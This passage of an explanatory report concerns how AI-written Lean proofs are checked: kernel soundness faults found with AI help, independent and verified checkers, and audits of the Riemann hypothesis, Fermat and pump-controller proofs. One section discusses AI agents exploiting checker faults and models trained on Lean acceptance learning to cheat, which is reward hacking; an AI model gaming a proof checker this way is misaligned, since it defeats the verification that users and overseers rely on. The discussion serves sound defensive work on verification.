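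| Fault | Who found it | When Lean's developers had fixed it | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 14484, in the kernel | Patrick Hulin, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 July | The fault did not affect comparator |
| Issue 14576, in the kernel (Collatz) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | 28 July | Current nanoda did not have the fault; a week-old nanoda accepted the disproof; lean4lean had the same fault |
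| Several more programming mistakes in the kernel | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with an AI specialised in cybersecurity | 1 August | Nanoda caught all of them |
| Reuse of earlier comparison results in the kernel | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Version 4.34.0, 14 September | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| A missing check on some terms in the kernel | Selsam, with the same models | Version 4.34.0 | Nanoda accepted the false proof; developers believe lean4lean would not |
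| Memory handling in the runtime, the code that supports running Lean programs | Selsam, with the same models | Version 4.34.0 | The fault did not affect kernels built without Lean's runtime |

Version 4.34.0 also made the kernel recheck some of the rules it generates and limited the size of the numbers it will compute. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a further runtime fault, which a later section covers with the compiler and runtime problems.

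Rocq had faults too, and two were still unrepaired when OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, recorded them. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes a case where Rocq's kernel stops enforcing a rule that keeps out paradoxes. Rocq's list of assumptions does not reveal this, so a clean list does not show that the rule was enforced. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* concerns the check that recursive definitions eventually stop. The demonstration derives a contradiction using two added axioms, but these are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the contradiction comes from the faulty check. Rocq's developers had proposed a fix but not yet adopted it.

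Only deliberately constructed input can trigger the three faults repaired in Lean 4.34.0, so a mathematician who writes an honest proof is very unlikely to hit one. This is less reassuring for a buyer who receives millions of lines from an AI system, because the system might have searched for a fault.

### A faulty checker or a faulty logic

De Moura calls the Collatz fault an implementation bug. Lean's logic forbids the step, but the kernel accepted it because of a programming mistake. A fault in the logic itself would be worse, because every correct checker would accept the contradiction, so adding more checkers would not help. Bertrand Russell found a fault of this kind in the set theory of 1901, which allowed a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, which is a contradiction.

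Hales's October 2026 assessment of Lean's reliability begins with its logic. Lean uses a form of type theory, which Russell introduced and which makes it a syntax error to write down the set behind his paradox, the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates standard set theory into a relative of Lean's logic and a version of that logic back into set theory. The translation back needs extra axioms about inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist.

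Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give a more exact comparison. Let Z stand for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus the axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Werner and the logician Mario Carneiro had already established that

Lean's logic is consistent ⇔ Z is consistent

so a contradiction in either would produce one in the other. This leaves a gap, because a system can be free of contradictions and still prove a false statement about numbers. Bresolin and Mamino prove that, for every statement φ in the language of second-order arithmetic,

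Lean's logic proves φ ⇔ Z proves φ

Second-order arithmetic deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, and it can express a great deal about what programs do. Anyone who trusts Z has equal reason to trust Lean's logic for such statements. Set theorists have studied axioms of this kind for decades without finding a contradiction, though nobody can prove from the axioms themselves that there is none.

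These results are about a logic on paper, and they don't show that the kernel, which is a program, implements that logic correctly. Hales's reassurance about type theory is well founded, but it would have been just as true on the day Kumar's disproof passed. One of the LessWrong post's two authors would like Lean to have a written mathematical specification, so that its logic is no longer defined by "whatever the kernel accepts".

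### Many independent checkers

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site where anyone can submit one, and by December it had 36, according to Breitner. The site includes tests based on the Collatz exploit. If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one has a fault.

To see what a second checker adds, suppose that an accidental error slips past each of two checkers with a probability of 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure). If they fail independently, the error slips past both with probability

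1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This calculation fails if an author looks for faults and builds a proof that exploits a different one in each checker, as Kumar's proof did. Checkers may also share faults. Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the Collatz fault because it copied the official kernel's treatment of the definitions involved. The check added in September had been missing from both nanoda and the official kernel, although different people wrote them.

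Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the resources they use. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Paulson objects that Lean puts too much into its kernel and then uses a lot of memory to store full proofs so that other programs can recheck them. Paulson prefers an older design, which goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner, in which only a small protected part of the program can create a theorem. The system applies the rules of inference as it goes, so it doesn't need to store the proof.

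Paulson wrote this on 30 July. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further mistakes Selsam had found in the kernel. Those mistakes were already known, and nobody had submitted the proofs involved as real results, so Paulson's historical remark may still be true. But it no longer supports the conclusion that a second checker adds nothing.

Stored proofs also suit the hospital because they let the kernel run in a separate process that the author's code cannot reach. De Moura considers this separation one of their main advantages. Lean's developers have moved somewhat closer to Paulson's view on kernel size. They are simplifying Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write, and are working on simpler kernels.

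### Checkers with their own proofs

Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Carneiro had worked for years on such a proof for lean4lean, but at the time of the Collatz disproof it did not yet cover the kind of definition involved. De Moura thinks trying to finish that part would have exposed the fault.

Looking for a faster route, Breitner asked Claude on 30 July to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps in a simple system of set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner gave it up. Its successor, con-leche, has one proof that covers every run, so it doesn't have to justify each step again. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's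 close supervision, and that Lean included con-leche by mid-October.

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to let AI write programs and proofs but not the checker. With con-leche, an AI system wrote the checker as well. The case for trusting con-leche is the same as for the pump controller, because an existing kernel has verified a theorem about each.

That theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each statement S corresponds to a set [S], and each proof p of S corresponds to a member of that set:

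con-leche accepts p as a proof of S ⇒ [p] ∈ [S]

The statement `False` corresponds to the empty set. Since the empty set has no members, con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`.

A checker that rejected every proof would satisfy this theorem too, so users also need evidence that con-leche accepts valid proofs. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, executing 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

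Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. No proof within that theory could remove this assumption, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a fault in the kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. Somebody also has to read the theorem about con-leche and judge whether its definitions describe what a checker should do. This is an ordinary statement audit, but experts need to do it only once.

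Con-leche's theorem also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version, con-ron, and then proved that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would probably get past both versions only if the Lean and Rust compilers had separate faults.

De Moura warns that the current method of exporting a whole project and rechecking it does not scale to very large projects. One recent project has more than 50 million lines, far more than Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and some people in the Lean community propose libraries of over a billion lines. Lean's developers want more compact export files and checkers that can process a project in stages. In November, people nevertheless used con-leche on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the next section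 describes.

### Would an AI system exploit a fault unasked?

Breitner wrote in December 2026 that the worry about AI agents choosing to exploit a fault in Lean was still theoretical. Breitner, who builds Lean checkers and is well placed to hear of such cases, had not seen an agent try it without being explicitly asked, and had seen "only publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. But a successful exploit would look like an ordinary proof until somebody rechecked it, and agents may behave differently when developers train them harder on proving theorems.

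Hales offers reassurance about the logic, and Breitner about how agents have behaved so far. Even if both are right, the checkers' code can contain mistakes, and AI found real faults there when people asked it to look. Anyone who receives a proof from an AI system therefore has good reason to use several up-to-date checkers, including one that has itself been proved correct.

Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, have bet $256 on whether this will be enough. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. The flaw may be a fault in Lean or a subtle error in the theorem statement.

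Max argues that AI companies will train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. Max adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the faults it found in Lean or found some because a model had cheated during training.

Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more faults and expects some AI system to exploit them, but thinks people will notice in time. An exploit must fit into the exported file, which experts can safely inspect in many ways. The malformed definition in the Collatz disproof, for instance, produces an error when somebody writes it out as ordinary Lean code. Thomas concedes that this analysis barely applies to attacks that exploit a mistake in the trusted statement, where every checker would be right to accept the proof.

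## How was the work divided when the largest AI-written proofs were checked?

In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Mark Adams argued that major formal proofs need independent auditors. By then people had formalised three famous theorems, in scripts of 50,000 to 500,000 lines, and hardly anyone outside the projects had examined the results. A sceptic could download and rerun the scripts, but a successful run shows only that a proof assistant accepted something. Adams wanted auditors to establish what it had accepted.

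### The audit of the Kepler proof

The largest of the three was the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the same share as a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Hales announced a proof on paper in 1998. It had about 300 pages and relied on some 40,000 lines of code. After five years, its referees would say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales then organised a formal proof, which a team completed in 2014.

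Adams's list of what could still be wrong includes the risks described earlier, from a wrong definition to a fault in the proof assistant. It also includes some risks that come with large projects. The scripts might not run on another machine, and the parts of the proof, which the team had split over about 600 separate sessions, might not fit together.

The project had paid cash for proofs of about 700 lemmas, and around ten people contributed. Adams thought an auditor should assume malicious intent, because a contributor who knew of a fault in the proof assistant might exploit it for money or recognition.

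Adams printed a page of the Kepler proof with a false lemma hidden in it to show how little a reader gains from reading the scripts. Adams had changed one exponent from 2 to 4, and the proof assistant still accepted the lemma because a function called `eval`, defined in another file, could pass off ordinary data as a theorem. The scripts used the name `eval` more than 30 times for unrelated things, so even a reader who knew about the function could easily have missed it.

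Adams's method avoids the scripts. The auditor exports the elementary proof steps, replays them in a simpler system, and examines only the final theorem, its definitions, the axioms and the display settings in that system. When Adams tried this on the main part of the Kepler proof, the export took about seven hours, and the replay in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant built for checking, took another six. A replay in a second system gave the same theorem, and nobody had added an axiom. The page with the false lemma would have failed during the export.

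Then Adams read the theorem. It concerns spheres of radius 1, and it uses a set V of points for their centres. Write N(V, r) for the number of centres within distance r of the origin. The formal statement is that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

N(V, r) ≤ πr³/√18 + c·r²

The formula does not mention density, so Adams had to work out why it expresses Kepler's claim. Dividing by r³ gives

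N(V, r)/r³ ≤ π/√18 + c/r

A sphere of radius 1 has volume 4π/3 and the large sphere around the origin has volume 4πr³/3, so the left side is approximately the share of the large sphere that the small ones fill. As r grows, c/r approaches 0, leaving π/√18, or about 0.74. Adams next looked up "packing" and found that it means a set of points at least 2 apart, which is correct for spheres of radius 1.

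The audit stopped before Adams had read the definitions of distance, ball and counting, and it left out the three large computer calculations on which the theorem still depended. Adams had also worked on the Kepler project, so the audit was not independent. It is still a good model of the human task, because Adams needed a short mathematical argument to connect a formula of a few lines with a claim that everyone in the field already understood. Adams compared the finished product to a safety case, the documented argument engineers prepare when seeking approval for safety-critical equipment.

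### Buzzard's four questions

In September 2025, after an AI system had helped prove a strong form of the Prime Number Theorem, Rute (2025) asked in *Checking large AI generated projects* how anyone should verify work of that size. Rute proposed that a person inspect a small template containing only the main theorem and its definitions, an arrangement like the one comparator now provides. The inspection was manageable because the theorem used only one definition from outside Mathlib. Rute expected human review to become the bottleneck as such projects multiplied.

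Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, turned this kind of advice into four questions on 12 November 2026. Slightly shortened from the wording in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, they are:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A human needs to judge only whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. Buzzard thinks this is typically easy for a Lean expert, except where the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. A large enough computer can do the rest of the checking.

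### The Riemann hypothesis

Eight days later Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. No paper accompanied it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Readers had to rely on machines to check the argument and on people to check that the Lean statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis.

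The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), where s is a complex number. If the real part of s is greater than 1, then ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The values of s for which ζ(s) = 0 are its zeros, and they determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are well understood. Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2.

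Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the statement from Mathlib. In ordinary notation it is

∀ s ∈ ℂ: ζ(s) = 0 ∧ ¬(∃ n ∈ ℕ: s = −2(n + 1)) ∧ s ≠ 1 ⇒ Re(s) = 1/2

In words, if s is a zero of the zeta function, is not one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, and is not 1, then its real part is 1/2.

This statement is short, but a reader still has to check each condition. Since n can be 0 in Lean, −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are exactly the zeros that the hypothesis leaves out. If the formula used n + 2 instead, it would not exclude −2, and the statement would be false. ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there by convention. The condition s ≠ 1 keeps that value out of the hypothesis.

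A reader must also be sure that the function Mathlib calls `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Experts had examined its definition before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a journal article, described the definition and the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis 16 months before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have shaped either of them to suit the proof. Mathlib also contains known facts about the function. The article lists one of them, ζ(2) = π²/6, which would probably have been impossible to prove from a wrong definition.

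The machine checks took much of a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded these results on 20 November:

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Replaying every file through Lean's kernel | No rejections | about 18:17 |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads | 21:19 |
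| con-leche's comparison of the theorems with a separate statement file | All five theorems match | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted, after Sutherland raised a step limit for five files | about 21:55 |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time had given no verdict, because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche. A buyer who runs several checkers needs to know whether a checker rejected a proof or gave no verdict.

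The statement file in the table is Rute's template. It contains the release's five main theorems with their proofs left blank, and it imports only Mathlib. Exported with every definition it depends on, it takes up 0.35 gigabytes, compared with 61.6 gigabytes for the exported proof. The smaller export still has 51,692 definitions and supporting results, far too many for anyone to read in a day, so the checkers relied on the people who had reviewed Mathlib over several years. Sutherland confirmed that this was the Mathlib in use by comparing 8,322 of its compiled files, byte for byte, with the official copies.

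On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered each of Buzzard's questions. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's release was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers by different programmers had accepted the proof. On these grounds the communities certified the statement and the proof as correct.

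Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check on the university's servers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted all of them on a second pass. The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checker Nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved results) that the theorems rely on.

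Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of AI models that had helped to write the proof. Adams would probably have objected to an auditor who used the author's assistant. The objection would be serious if people had to trust the tool's report, but they can run the checkers again without Claude, because Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and the commands, and Rubinstein published the scripts. The dozens of matching exports also make it very unlikely that one faulty or falsified run affected the result.

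A shorter proof followed on 25 November. Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, rewrote the development in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein found that the five theorem statements were identical to the old ones, so nobody had to audit them again. The new proof still had to be checked by machine, and all six kernels that come with Lean accepted it after a run of about five hours. Rubinstein's servers did not allow the usual sandbox, but Sutherland ran the check in one and got the same result.

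This would let an AI system replace a long safety proof with a shorter one, or the hospital's pump controller with a faster one, without the hospital having to repeat its statement audit, as long as the specification and its definitions stayed the same. The hospital would only have to run the checkers on the new files.

These checks certified the proof without explaining why the Riemann hypothesis is true, which mathematicians also want to understand. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and still leaves 13 hypotheses without a full proof. Another guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean files.

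### The statements about Dirichlet L-functions

The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge's release proves four further theorems. The most important extends the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in regular sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on. Each L-function comes from a Dirichlet character χ, a rule that assigns a complex number to every whole number in a repeating pattern and respects multiplication. Where the sum settles to a value,

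L(s, χ) = χ(1)/1ˢ + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …

If χ(n) is 1 for every n, this is the zeta function again.

Mathlib already had definitions of these functions and a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but no vetted statement of the extended hypothesis. The comparison with the statement file shows that the release proves the statements in that file, but someone still has to judge whether they are the right statements. Readers also need to be careful with the name "GRH" (generalized Riemann hypothesis), which, as Sutherland points out, here covers only Dirichlet L-functions.

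The wording is also harder to get right because the zeros to exclude differ from one character to another. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* contains a separate formal version with three cases. It excludes the negative even integers for the zeta function, the negative odd integers for odd characters, and 0 and the negative even integers for the remaining even characters. This version covers only primitive characters, those that do not come from a character with a shorter pattern.

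A small example shows what can happen with the others. Let χ(n) be 1 when n is odd and 0 when n is even. Its L-function is the zeta function without the even terms. Those terms add up to ζ(s)/2ˢ, so

L(s, χ) = (1 − 1/2ˢ) · ζ(s)

This is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, for instance at s = 2πi/ln 2, which is about 9.06i and has real part 0. Copying the Riemann statement and replacing ζ by L would therefore produce a false statement. Alpöge's theorem covers all Dirichlet characters, including this one, so its statement must account for such zeros.

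The kernel protects against that mistake, since a false statement has no valid proof. But an author could also make the opposite mistake of stating a theorem weaker than the real hypothesis, by excluding too many zeros or leaving out some of the characters. The kernel doesn't protect against this, because the weaker theorem could still have a valid proof. Rubinstein therefore set out all five theorems exactly as they appear in Lean and explained why they express the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions. That explanation was the new human work, and most of it had been unnecessary for the Riemann hypothesis itself.

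### Fermat's Last Theorem and the OpenAI papers

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement caused no trouble. Asher (2026) reports in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* that it requires a, b and c to be greater than 0, which avoids the slip with zeros described earlier. The difficulty was the size of the code. Buzzard downloaded the roughly 13 million lines, tried to compile them in a sandbox and quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that no verdict was possible until the code compiled.

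Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled and passed comparator on that machine, as Buzzard announced in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026). Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling all of Mathlib.

So the proof's author also supplied the computer on which the outside expert checked it. Nobody had reason to suspect Anthropic of tampering, and Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the known proof of the theorem was sound. A hospital would have fewer other reasons to trust a proof about a pump if the pump's supplier also supplied the only machine that could check it. By November the problem was smaller. Sutherland published the exported Riemann proof so that others could check it without compiling anything, and con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory to do so. An ordinary laptop has less than that, but an organisation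 can rent a machine with enough.

Asher also had AI agents compare parts of the Fermat proof with the papers it follows. Many intermediate results differed, often because the Lean version covered only the special case that the proof needed. Asher found no mathematical error, and the differences do not affect the final theorem. They would matter to anyone using the Lean code as evidence that every result in the papers is correct.

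Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make this point about another AI-written proof in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. Hales recounts that in September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came with a formal version in Lean, but Bastounis and colleagues show that the Lean version does not correspond to the written one. An AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the written argument may still contain a mistake.

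They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, because the general problem is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Careful people can still settle the meaning of a particular sentence, and a mismatch between two arguments does not make the formal theorem doubtful. Buyers of a safety proof should therefore not assume that the kernel has checked an AI system's plain-English account of why the design is safe.

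Some of the OpenAI papers of October 2026 had a more basic problem. Of about 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38, or 13%, for which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is instead Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, and Buzzard's impression was that the company had published before some of the formal versions were complete.

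Such a file can compile, use only the standard axioms and pass every kernel, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the paper's title would be wrong to think that Lean had confirmed the conjecture. Similarly, if an AI system supplied a file called `PumpSafety` along with the pump controller, the file might prove only that the controller counts motor steps correctly, which is one step toward proving the 10 mg limit. Comparator would reject that file if the hospital had written its own statement of the dose limit beforehand.

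### A famous conjecture and a new safety requirement

The Riemann case went smoothly partly because people had long agreed on what they wanted proved. Riemann published the conjecture in 1859, and generations of mathematicians have worked with it since, many of whom would notice a wrong formula. When the proof arrived, Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the conjecture that specialists had examined.

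A new safety requirement has no such history. The hospital's dose limit may exist in a single document, and whoever formalises it has to decide things the document does not specify, such as whether the drug counts as delivered when it leaves the pump or when it reaches the patient through a tube. The formula given earlier uses the moment it leaves the pump. That may be right, but no mathematical tradition settles the question, and two competent engineers could disagree.

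The chemical engineer Tyler Josephson raised a related concern in the discussion that Rute started. His group was preparing to formalise scientific work on a large scale, and expected problems of meaning to be far more prominent there than in mathematics. Science would need many custom definitions that Mathlib lacks, and its literature is much less precise. Safety engineering has the same difficulties and often less literature to consult.

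A safety proof may also have less outside evidence to support it. Rute observed that nobody would doubt the Prime Number Theorem even if the AI-written proof were wrong, because mathematicians had known the result for a century. Fermat's Last Theorem was also already accepted. For a newly written controller, the formal proof may be the main reason to believe that it keeps to the limit. Dozens of experts are also unlikely to volunteer to rebuild the proof within a day, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

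The hospital can change the statement it wants proved, whereas mathematicians could not replace the Riemann hypothesis with an easier statement and still claim to have proved it. The hospital can ask its clinicians what they meant, and if the auditors find the formal requirement too hard to read, it can choose a simpler limit that is at least as strict and have the controller proved to meet that limit instead.

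## Is a specification easier to audit than an implementation?

Levent Alpöge's first proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines and the statement it proves fits on one, so it was obvious that people should read the statement. The choice is less obvious for software. A hospital that receives a pump controller with a safety proof could still ask engineers to read the controller's code, as it would have without a proof. Auditing the specification is better only if it takes less work than reading the code or catches more mistakes.

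The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A specification is shorter than the implementation.
2. It describes what must hold, and leaves out how the program achieves it.
3. Once people have audited a specification, they can use it for many implementations.
4. A person can read a specification correctly.

mmapped.blog's *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock*, an essay by a programmer who has reviewed code for over a decade, applies the argument to everyday work. AI systems produce more code than people used to, with subtler mistakes, so reviewers want a summary they can trust. A function's name may mislead them, and a comment may be wrong. A formal specification is a better summary because a prover has confirmed that the code agrees with it. The blogger would read only the specification and then glance at the rest, to make sure that the AI had not cheated.

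### The length of specifications

In 2009, the developers of seL4, the operating system core mentioned earlier, finished proving that its C code behaves as an abstract specification describes. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, lists 8,700 lines of C, 600 lines of assembly code and 200,000 lines of proof (roughly 3,500 printed pages). The abstract specification has about 4,900 lines. The table compares these figures with those given earlier for the compiler CompCert.

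| System | Specification | Implementation | Proof | Specification as a share of the implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009 | about 4,900 lines | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 56% |
| CompCert | about 4,000 lines | about 6,000 lines | about 32,000 lines | 67% |

Both specifications are shorter than the code, but not by much. They are tiny compared with the proofs, but that comparison is misleading for software, because a hospital without a proof assistant would read the code, and nobody would have written the 200,000 lines of proof. The comparison makes sense in mathematics, where a reader without a proof assistant would have to read the proof, so a short statement saves nearly all the work.

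For seL4 the saving in 2009 was smaller still. The proof did not cover the 600 lines of assembly code or the 1,200 lines of C that start the system. Someone who wanted to rely on all of seL4 had to read those 1,800 lines as well as the specification, a total of 6,700 lines, compared with 9,300 for the whole implementation. Line counts are also only a rough guide to effort, because the specification is written in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle, and far fewer people can read Isabelle than C.

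Statements in mathematics can also be long. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Stating the theorem formally requires defining every family and every exception. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, more than the whole specification of seL4. Kevin Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture is even longer, with 10,000 lines of new code.

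Buzzard thinks that by far the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. Mathematicians already accept the classification. If a definition described the wrong group, the formal list would probably lack a group that exists, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. This is good evidence, though a proof would not reveal an extra entry if the statement only requires every simple group to be somewhere on the list. The hospital, by contrast, does not know in advance that a correct version of its safety requirement is provable for this controller, so a successful proof is only weak evidence that its formula expresses what the clinicians wanted.

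### Is a detailed specification just another program?

Programmers often object that a specification detailed enough to settle every question about a program's behaviour is itself a program. If so, auditing it means reviewing code in a less familiar language.

The history of seL4 gives this objection some support. The abstract specification describes what the system does in response to each input, so a reader has to follow a machine's behaviour case by case, even if the machine is simpler than the real one. The team also wrote a more detailed specification in the programming language Haskell, which could be run, as Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone report in *Experience Report* (2009). Buyers do not have to audit the Haskell version, because it is only a step in the proof that connects the abstract specification to the C code, but it shows how small the difference between a specification and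 a program can be.

But a specification can be a program and still be much easier to read than the code. The essay on mmapped.blog has a good small example in SPARK, a programming language with its own prover. SPARK keeps specifications in interface files, separate from the code. The blogger asked Anthropic's Claude to write a fast routine for raising a number to a power and to prove it correct, which took about an hour. In one version, the specification defines powers like this:

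power(b, 0) = 1

power(b, n) = b × power(b, n − 1) for n > 0

A computer could run this definition, but for the exponent 1,000,000 it would need a million multiplications, while Claude's routine needs 26. The routine squares repeatedly to get b, b², b⁴, b⁸ and so on, then multiplies together the powers whose exponents add up to 1,000,000. A specification doesn't need to be fast, so the slow definition was easy to write clearly, and a reader can see almost at once that it is right. The prover then establishes that the fast routine always gives the same result.

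The interface file made up about a quarter of the code, and mmapped.blog calls it a perfect summary, but it still needs careful reading. The example uses a number type that wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴, so the provably correct result for 2 to the power 64 is 0. That may suit a programmer who knows the type, but it would surprise anyone who read only the two equations. The specification also leaves out speed, which is the only reason to prefer the complicated routine. A comment in the interface file gives the number of multiplications, but the prover does not check comments.

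Another answer to the objection is that a safety proof does not require a full description of what a program does, because it has to establish only that the program never does certain things. A safety property can be far smaller than a description of the program's whole behaviour.

The drug pump is a case where the specification is easier to audit than the implementation. Its safety theorem is one line, plus the definitions of a run and of the total dose. A real controller would also have to run a display, sound alarms, monitor the battery and store the nurses' settings, and none of that appears in the formula. If the supplier added 50,000 lines of display code, the formula would stay the same. The AI system would have to prove that the new code cannot move the motor, but the hospital would have nothing more to audit.

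The same pump also shows where it fails. A controller that never runs the motor satisfies the dose limit, so the hospital will want a second requirement, that the pump gives a dose whenever a patient asks for one and is entitled to it. Somebody now has to define "entitled". A first attempt might be:

button pressed ∧ at least 8 minutes since the last dose ∧ the dose would not break the 10 mg limit ∧ drug left in the syringe ∧ no air in the tube ∧ not paused by a nurse ⇒ the pump delivers 1 mg within 5 seconds

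Each condition needs its own definition, and clinicians will think of exceptions. The list will end up much the same as the one the controller uses to determine whether to run the motor, so an auditor who reads the complete list has more or less reviewed the controller.

The formal statement of a safety property is short when the property limits something engineers can measure, such as a dose in milligrams, and holds regardless of why the program acts. It gets longer when the right action depends on the situation. Some prohibitions also need long formal statements. "The pump never harms the patient" is a short sentence, but a formal version would need a model of the patient.

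### One audit for many implementations

Even a long specification may be worth auditing if people use it often enough. Let s be the cost of auditing the specification, c the cost of reviewing one implementation, and n the number of implementations. The audit is cheaper when

s < n × c

Suppose that a line of seL4's specification takes three times as long to audit as a line of C takes to review (an invented figure). Auditing the 4,900-line specification would then take as long as reviewing 3 × 4,900 = 14,700 lines of C. Reviewing the 8,700 lines of C would be faster for a single version, but reviewing two complete versions would mean reading 17,400 lines, which would take longer than auditing the specification once.

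This calculation favours the specification too much, because engineers who have reviewed one version normally read only the changes in the next. If each new version changes a tenth of the code, reviewers read 870 new lines each time, and auditing the specification becomes less work overall only with the eighth version. But AI systems can easily rewrite a whole program instead of changing a tenth of it. Reviewers would then have to read all the code again, whereas an audited specification carries over, as the statements did with the shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

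Proof-carrying code worked this way in the 1990s, when a single published safety policy covered every packet filter. Mathlib does the same for definitions. Once reviewers have examined the new definitions for the Hodge conjecture and added them to the library, the next person can state a theorem about them briefly. Formal statements in mathematics look short in large part because other people have already audited the definitions they use.

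A specification can be reused only while the requirement stays the same. By 2015 the proof files for seL4 had grown to about 500,000 lines, and Trustworthy Systems attributes the growth to new features and additional proofs. A new feature usually needs a new passage in the specification, and somebody has to audit that passage.

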